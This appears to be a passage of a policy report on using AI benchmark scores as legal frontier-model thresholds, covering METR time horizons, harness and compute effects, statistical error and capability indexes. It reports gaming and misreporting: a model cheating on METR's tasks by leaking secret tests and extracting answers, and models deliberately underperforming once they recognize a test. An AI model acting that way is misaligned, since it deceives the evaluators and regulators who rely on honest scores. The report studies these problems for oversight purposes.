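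METR's test can distinguish two models even if their intervals overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* goes too far in arguing that the overlap prevents the test from distinguishing models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals reflect how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, much of that uncertainty affects both equally, so a task-by-task comparison can reveal a difference. A regulator would therefore get a clearer answer by comparing each new model with a reference model on one suite than by writing a number of hours into the law.

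### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a long task by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

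| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. Transformer's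 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* draws a similar comparison from the 11.3-hour figure, which puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6.

With an eight-hour threshold, all three point estimates would put Sol above the line. With a 16-hour threshold, its status would depend entirely on how cheating is scored. If crossing the threshold brings legal duties, METR's usual rule could help a developer avoid them, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score. It would be better to close the loophole in the task and run it again. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a regulator would need to standardize that wording too.

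### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a perfectly measured horizon might overstate what a model can do outside the test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A program must be able to score each task, which leaves little room for judgment. The model has no colleagues or competitors to deal with. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake severely.

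OpenAI's records of its own research allow a rough comparison with METR's figures. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, while the rate on two- to four-hour tasks reached 46%. By comparison, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a curve as steep as Opus 4.5's should succeed on about 69% of three-hour tasks. Placing each of OpenAI's two task groups at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and fitting a logistic curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the difference from METR's figures is large.

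In a detailed reading of the same data, Naam also estimates OpenAI's horizon for 80% success at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates Google's at nine minutes. Based on the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, he would expect horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

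The large ratios depend partly on that extrapolation. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the four hours on METR's chart for Mythos Preview. Much of that difference could come from how the two organizations count human time. METR uses the time needed by someone new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, four of METR's hours would take an insider 24 minutes. That would still leave some of the gap, particularly as OpenAI's researchers had newer models in October than Mythos Preview.

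OpenAI's figures have problems too. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI acknowledged in November that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Changes in the tasks could also hide progress if researchers gave better agents harder work of the same length. Company records are useful for checking a benchmark, but they would make a poor threshold because every company delegates different work.

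METR accepts much of the criticism. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, and that agents perform worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In a November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but cautioned that the index behind this estimate consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real gain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

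METR defends the trend with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied a similar method to areas including self-driving and computer use, where the data are often less reliable. It found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The growth therefore does not seem limited to software tasks, but a figure such as eight hours applies only to the kind of task that produced it. As with the maintainers' stricter code reviews, if the tests overstated every model's horizon equally, the models' order would not change. But a developer that trained heavily on tidy, checkable tasks might overtake a rival whose model is better at everything else.

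### Longer and messier tests

METR has started to test for that danger. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

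Tasks like these would be harder to game than a programming test, but they again require human judges, who can disagree. Such a test also cannot rank the models while none of them produces a useful evaluation.

Another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", has neither a fixed ceiling nor a pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in July 2026. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. Each run could cost up to $10,000. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

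GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The trial separated the newer models from the older ones on a task where improvement is still possible, and it included the cost of computation, which a time horizon does not include. But it used a single task, and the human baseline depends on interviews with two volunteers and an AI model's estimate of how long each improvement took.

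## How much a score depends on the way the test is run

Two careful testers can get very different benchmark scores from the same model, even though a legal threshold implies that the score is a property of the model. They may put different software around the model, give it different amounts of computation, or fail to notice that a run has gone wrong. Each of these can move a score by ten points or more. Chance shifts it by a few more points, which is enough to change the legal status of a model close to the threshold.

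### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest evidence on harnesses comes from ARC Prize, which ran GPT-6 Astra through the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replace older parts of a long history with a summary (compaction). Runs cost $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness and $17,000 to $23,000 on the Provider Adapter.

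| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by almost nothing on the other. If a statute named ARC-AGI-3 but not the harness or the effort setting, Astra's score could be anywhere between 17.5% and 99.9%.

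Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

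Scores from different harnesses can't be meaningfully compared. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

Either of Astra's scores could be defended under a law on "capabilities". The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same interface, so a better memory system can't be mistaken for a better model. That suits the EU's comparative definition. But a common interface isn't necessarily fair, because it handicaps a model whose developer trained it to keep its reasoning. The Provider Adapter avoids this handicap. It also better reflects what customers would use, since they would have little reason to choose the weaker setup, especially when it costs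 more.

The second argument seems better for a law concerned with what a model can do in the world. But it needs a limit on which harnesses are allowed, or companies would design them for the test. Noqta reports that François Chollet of ARC Prize would ban harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer. In ARC Prize's own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness tuned to particular public games.

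Some claims are also impossible to check. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The official score comes from games that outsiders can't access, so the two scores probably come from different games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that it can't verify self-reported scores.

A regulator could therefore test each model, including the reference model, with its own provider's general-purpose features. The standard harness would still help check how much of a lead comes from the software.

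### The computing budget

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models could use far more tokens than testers usually allow and submit up to 999 answers per task. In half of the runs, they got automatic feedback on whether an answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
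|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming tests were small mostly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%, but does not specify whether that is in percentage points or a relative increase.

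HealthBench, which grades medical advice against doctors' criteria, is the exception, because all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and models have no such check for medical advice.

The scoring rules account for part of the other gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they weren't. Even when models got no feedback, the study gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct. A programmer or hacker often gets immediate feedback from the computer, but someone asking a hard chemistry question doesn't, so a regulator should allow feedback on coding and cyber tests but not on exams.

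AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. It compared 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, using the cheapest successful run for each, and describes the result as a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{b}, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

On this reading, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. The number rises faster under AISI's rule of thumb, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The two estimates don't quite agree, so the only safe conclusion is that long tasks need much larger token budgets.

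A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so they would meet an eight-hour threshold only with the larger budget. Progress also looks faster with that budget. The horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

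Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A small token budget therefore narrows the measured gap between frontier models and other models, and the law depends on measuring that gap. If the reference model is a year old, a test with a small budget will tend to make it look closer to newer models than it is.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit of $1,000 per benchmark could cause this problem. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, $1,000 spread over 100 tasks buys between 200,000 and one million tokens per task, which is too few for most of the tests in the table. However, agents mostly reread earlier text, and developers usually charge much less for that. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85. At that rate, $1,000 could buy about 12 million tokens per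 task. A dollar limit could therefore be tight or generous, depending on the developer's prices.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs cut off at one million tokens could still distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But the study also found it hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model would solve, so short runs are better for initial screening than for a final assessment.

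For models near the line, a regulator could keep raising the budget until the score levels off. AISI's paper measures the remaining growth from the score $y$ at the full budget $B$ and at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The paper calls growth weak when $g$, the gain in score per tenfold increase in tokens, is below one percentage point. A model that scores 60% with five million tokens and 62% with ten million has a $g$ of 6.6, so the tester should try a larger budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off, though on AISI's cyber tasks most models were still improving at the largest budget.

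AISI expects the cost per success to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise as more of the tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. But an expensive test can still be realistic, since $85 is cheap for an attempt at 20 hours of expert work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that cost more because they do bigger jobs from models that cost more for the same job.

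### How DeepSeek-R1 came third from last

A low score sometimes only means that the test didn't work. In the table by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, ranks fifth.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
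| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

R1 got only 14 of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond right, which should have been a warning, because guessing would have given far more. If R1 was as accurate as V3 on the questions it finished, it finished only about one in eight. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model in the table, scored 1.5% on GPQA Diamond but 80.5% on HumanEval, so it probably had a similar problem.

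Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the R1 failure and call the table illustrative. But in a real screening, R1 would have failed the first step, which requires at least 65% on MMLU-Pro, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it again. Their test instructions don't prevent this from happening again, because they specify the prompt style, randomness setting and number of runs for each exam, but no token limit.

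Testers could catch most such cases by reporting how many answers a model failed to finish and by investigating any score clearly below chance before counting it. A partial failure would be harder to spot. If R1 had finished three quarters of the questions, its score would have looked like a normal result from a weaker model.

### Three questions out of 198

Mistral Large's shortfall of 0.05 against GPT-4o was worth only about three questions on GPQA Diamond. Its score on that test was 41.9%, with a standard error of

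$$\sqrt{\frac{0.419 \times 0.581}{198}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.6 points it needed. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 49%. With the errors from the other three tests, the combined score has a standard error of roughly 0.13.

A regulator could account for this with a confidence rule, but would then have to decide whether a model counts as above or below the threshold when its score is too close to tell. The table below treats GPT-4o's score as a fixed threshold and uses one-sided 95% confidence.

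| Rule | Lowest score covered | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The score reaches the line | 0.99 | 9 |
| The regulator must show that the model is above the line | 1.21 | 7 |
| The developer must show that the model is below the line | 0.78 | 11 |

The second rule removes Qwen2.5-72B and even GPT-4o. The third admits Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini, although the separate minimum on MMLU-Pro would still exclude GPT-4o-mini. That model falls 1.8 points short of the minimum, about four standard errors on a test of 12,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

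The third rule suits a first filter, where missing a capable model is a worse mistake than flagging a less capable one. It also gives developers a reason to want precise tests, since a noisy test flags more of their models. Under the second rule, a developer benefits from a small, noisy test.

Adding questions reduces the margin of error, but slowly. To shrink the 95% margin to 0.05, the tests would need about 18 times as many questions, or more than 3,500 for GPQA Diamond. Running the same 198 questions several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. As with METR's tasks, comparing two models question by question usually reduces the error further.

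The top models usually have nearly equal scores. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the three leading models on Artificial Analysis' general index scored 59, 58 and 57 in November 2026. A change in the test settings could easily reverse their order.

### When a low score pays

A legal threshold gives some companies a reason to want a low score, despite the commercial value of a high one. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that a developer can lower its score by training its model to do worse on the tests or by running a capable model badly, which they call underelicitation. They also propose several countermeasures.

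Reputation gives developers a reason not to lower their scores, since a lower score makes the product look worse. This should deter a large drop but not a small one. Qwen2.5-72B was 0.115 above the line, and about seven more wrong answers on GPQA Diamond would have taken it below. Few customers would notice that drop of 3.5 points, or one standard error. Reputation also fails as a deterrent if a company can advertise one score and report another. Astra has two legitimate scores on ARC-AGI-3 that are 37 points apart. The law could prevent this by requiring the company to report the highest score it has published, with the settings that produced it.

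The ban on training on the test questions relies on statistical analysis and whistleblowers for enforcement. Statistical analysis could reveal a model that is excellent at everything except one exam, but seven extra mistakes among 198 questions would look like bad luck. A whistleblower might expose even a small manipulation, but only if someone who knows about it is willing to speak.

Detailed test instructions are meant to make underelicitation difficult, and Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely on the question-and-answer tests. DeepSeek-R1's result is a strong counterexample, because a developer could deliberately get the same result by setting a low token limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that underelicitation is easier on agent tests, since the proposed harness is only a short list of tools.

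The last countermeasure is the most useful. If the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the developer says it used, the regulator's score takes precedence. This catches a developer that lies about its methods, but not one that openly chooses weak ones. If OpenAI had declared the Standard harness and reported 62.7% for Astra, the regulator would have repeated the test, got the same score and had no grounds to object. The regulator should be free to use any general-purpose settings that customers can buy, and the higher score should count unless it came from cheating, contamination or a harness designed for the test.

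Developers could also exploit chance by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest score. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold and errors are independent between runs, each run has an even chance of scoring below it, so the lowest of five runs would fall below it about 97% of the time. To prevent this, the rules should fix the number of runs in advance and require the developer to submit all of them.

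### Models that recognize a test

A model might also lower its own score. Developers and outside testers have reported models remarking in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. In some experiments, models gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score would have consequences they had reason to avoid. The researchers designed those situations to see whether models could do this, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary testing.

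A model that recognizes a test would score lower if it had a reason to do badly, and could score higher if it looked for a way to fool the grader, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's long tasks. Recognition alone doesn't make it less able to answer a physics question. There is no good general estimate of either effect on reasoning or coding benchmarks, so a regulator can't simply correct scores for them. It could give the model some of the same problems worded as ordinary customer requests and compare the results. A large gap would justify a closer look, although the change in wording might also explain it.

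### Who should run the tests

Developers can test their own models with little extra work, because they know which settings work and usually run the popular benchmarks anyway. But they also choose the settings and decide which runs to report, and those choices can change a score by more than its distance from the threshold.

An outside tester removes much of that discretion. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the hidden puzzles, discloses donations from AI companies, and keeps staff with an interest in a company out of decisions about its models. But ARC Prize is a small nonprofit, and its testing has limits. It chooses which models to test and accepts only commercial services with revenue above $10 million a month, so it could miss a capable model from a small company, the kind a regulator most needs to find. It uses a single run rather than an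 average of several. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent professional auditors with secure access to company records, staff and the models' inner workings. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. An auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to report problems.

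Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Today's audits can therefore make a deliberately low score harder to hide, but they can't rule one out.

A public body such as AISI doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests and can afford larger budgets than a nonprofit can. It still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Anthropic, for example, supplied the versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. AISI's main experiment ran each model ten times on each of 398 tasks, or almost 4,000 runs, and no regulator has the capacity to do that for every model on the market.

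Developers could run the cheap screening test and submit complete logs, including those of failed runs. A public body, or an auditor that it appoints and pays, would then retest every model near the threshold with hidden questions and a larger budget. It should also retest a few randomly chosen models from those far below the threshold, because a failed or deliberately weak run can give a strong model a score too low to trigger a retest.

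## Combining scores into one number and choosing where to draw the line

Testing gives a regulator a dozen or more scores for each model, but the regulator must make a yes-or-no decision about whether the model counts as frontier under the law. The regulator can combine the scores into a capability index and set one threshold on it, or set a separate threshold for each kind of task. It must also decide whether a threshold stays fixed or moves as the best models improve.

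### One scale for models and tests

The first-component formula in Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal requires scores for every model on the same tests. Developers rarely report these, because they drop old benchmarks and choose different new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be calculated with some scores missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A later version of the index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

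The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the observed scores. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models that have no test in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

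Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. For a model with an ability of 150, the exponent for the ARC-AGI puzzles is −0.21 × 4.6, or about −0.97, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the formula.

| Model's ability | WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
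|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

ARC-AGI distinguishes well between models that score around 145 on the index, but hardly at all between those above 160. By the index's formula, going from 50% to 51% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.2 index points, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3, or about three months' progress at the recent rate. Small errors on nearly saturated tests therefore make a leading model's ability hard to estimate precisely.

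Epoch AI publishes a 90% band around each score. The examples below come from its September 1, 2026 data, when it calculated the bands by refitting the index to resampled data. It has since switched to a Bayesian method.

| Model | ECI | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
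| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-5 has no band because its score is fixed at 150 by definition, and the other bands show where each model stands relative to the two anchors. This is convenient for a regulator that uses GPT-5 as its reference model. But Qwen3-Max's band is so wide that almost any line drawn in the 140s or 150s would leave it unclear whether the model is above or below the line.

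The index predicts other results fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, and the index also ranks Google's models, but the data and code are public, so outsiders can check the calculation.

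A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. This rule could exclude a very strong model, which may have few scores below 90%. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, has no general ECI score. A regulator using such an index would need the power to require the missing tests.

### An index that changes its units

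The Artificial Analysis index is better known but much less stable, because each version uses a different list of tests. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the index went through three versions in about a week in September 2026. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and added new tests. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench and a test of business automation.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
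|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra tied at 61 on the earlier scale. In version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, six points behind Astra, although neither model had changed. Astra did better on the new tests, so no simple conversion could turn the same old score into both new ones.

By November the index had moved to version 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Its predecessor scored one point higher in early September, although Fable 5.2 did better on the tests published at its launch.

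Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. It removed a test that no longer distinguished the leading models, and it raised the share of hidden test material from 20% to 45%, which makes memorized answers less useful. The updated index works well for buyers who want to know today's best model, but a statute with a 60-point threshold would have covered both Astra and Fable 5.1 at the start of the month and neither a week later.

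The ECI avoids most of this problem because it estimates how hard each new test is instead of adding the score to an average. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says the rough plan is to keep the two anchors fixed as benchmarks are added. But old scores still shift a little whenever new data arrive. For example, published figures for GPT-6 Astra in September were 166 and 167. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the anchors, so a law based on the index should name a dated edition.

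The two indexes can also rank the leading models differently. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

### One number or a profile

An index built from 41 benchmarks is still useful if any one of them becomes contaminated or saturated. This is its main advantage over the single tests in the earlier sections, most of which were useful for a year or two. Like the first component, though, the index can hide what a model is good at. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

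*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues for a profile of scores across different abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses a leading theory of intelligence to divide human ability into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for working memory, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4.

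Hendrycks and colleagues say their total score can mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage could not learn from one day to the next, so they recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total. They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. They also think developers hide such weaknesses with workarounds, such as giving a model that can't remember its earlier work a very long record of it.

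A regulator should count what a model can do with a workaround. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, which an attacker could also use. The framework's ten areas also include hearing and speed on simple tasks, which have little to do with cyberattacks. And because the framework describes kinds of task but has no fixed set of questions, two graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that variation in a research tool, but a company near a legal threshold would not.

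Their point about uneven ability still holds for newer models. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a model that designed six working games for an undocumented keyboard in response to one request, but is still much worse than people at important parts of many jobs.

A middle option is to score models separately in each field but on the same scale as the overall score, as Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity in *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. The cybersecurity index draws on 34 extra benchmarks because the overall index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

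These domain scores would give a regulator a short profile of a model in common units. However, a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a score, which is thin evidence for a legal decision, and there is no separate index for long multistep tasks. Epoch AI also scales every domain to rise at the same pace as the general index, so the scores can't show whether coding is improving faster than mathematics.

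### Average, any or all

A regulator with separate scores for reasoning, coding and long tasks needs a rule for combining them. It could average the three scores, cover any model that reaches the threshold in at least one category, or cover only models that reach it in all three.

The scores published at the launch of Fable 5.2 show how much the rule matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results for one test each of coding, business workflows and scientific research, which don't exactly match the three categories. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, so the table combines them.

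| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | AutomationBench (workflows) | Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% | 74.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% | 68.1% | 58.3% |

If the line on each test is ten points below the best score, the lines are 59.9%, 43.9% and 64.6%. All three models are covered if they need to pass only one test, or if the regulator compares averages. If they must pass every test, Carbon is still covered, by 0.2 points on the research test, but Astra is not, because of its workflow score. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so a law that excluded it for a low score on office automation would be hard to defend.

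Random error also affects the rules differently. The table gives the chance that a model ends up covered, assuming that each category score has an independent error of the same size.

| Model's true position in every category | Average | Any one | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error above the line | 96% | 99.6% | 60% |
| Exactly on the line | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| One standard error below the line | 4% | 40% | 0.4% |

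Averaging the three scores is the most accurate method because errors partly cancel. Requiring a high score in all three categories misses many frontier models, which is the worse mistake for a first filter. It also makes evasion easy, since a developer has to do badly in only one category. If a high score in any one category were enough, the developer would have to do badly in all three, but one saturated or contaminated test could qualify half the models on the market.

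It seems best to combine the average with a stricter version of "any", so that a model is covered if its average reaches the line or if any single category score is well above it. Raising the single-category line by one standard error reduces the 40% in the table to about 7%. The rule would still cover a specialist model that was clearly ahead in coding, but a lucky result on one test would rarely be enough.

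### A fixed score, a reference model or a distance from the best

The line can be a fixed score, a reference model's score, or a set distance below the best current model. A fixed score is the easiest to write down and apply, as long as the scale keeps its meaning. A line based on a reference model moves when the tests change, because the tester scores that model again on the new version. The Artificial Analysis versions from September provide a small trial of all three options, with GPT-6 Astra as the model being classified.

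| Rule | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 points | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| At least as good as Fable 5.1 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Within five points of the best | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Tying the law to a reference model protects it against a change of units, but not against a change in what the index measures. Astra caught up with Fable 5.1 because the new tests suited it. The distance rule gave the same result for each version here, but partly by luck, because Astra only just qualified in the first. The rule also treats a five-point gap as equally important in every version, even though the scores had been compressed.

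Two published definitions draw the line by time instead of points. Brundage and colleagues, in their proposal for auditing AI companies, define frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They would require a basic audit for all of these systems and a deeper one for the companies closest to the leading edge. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

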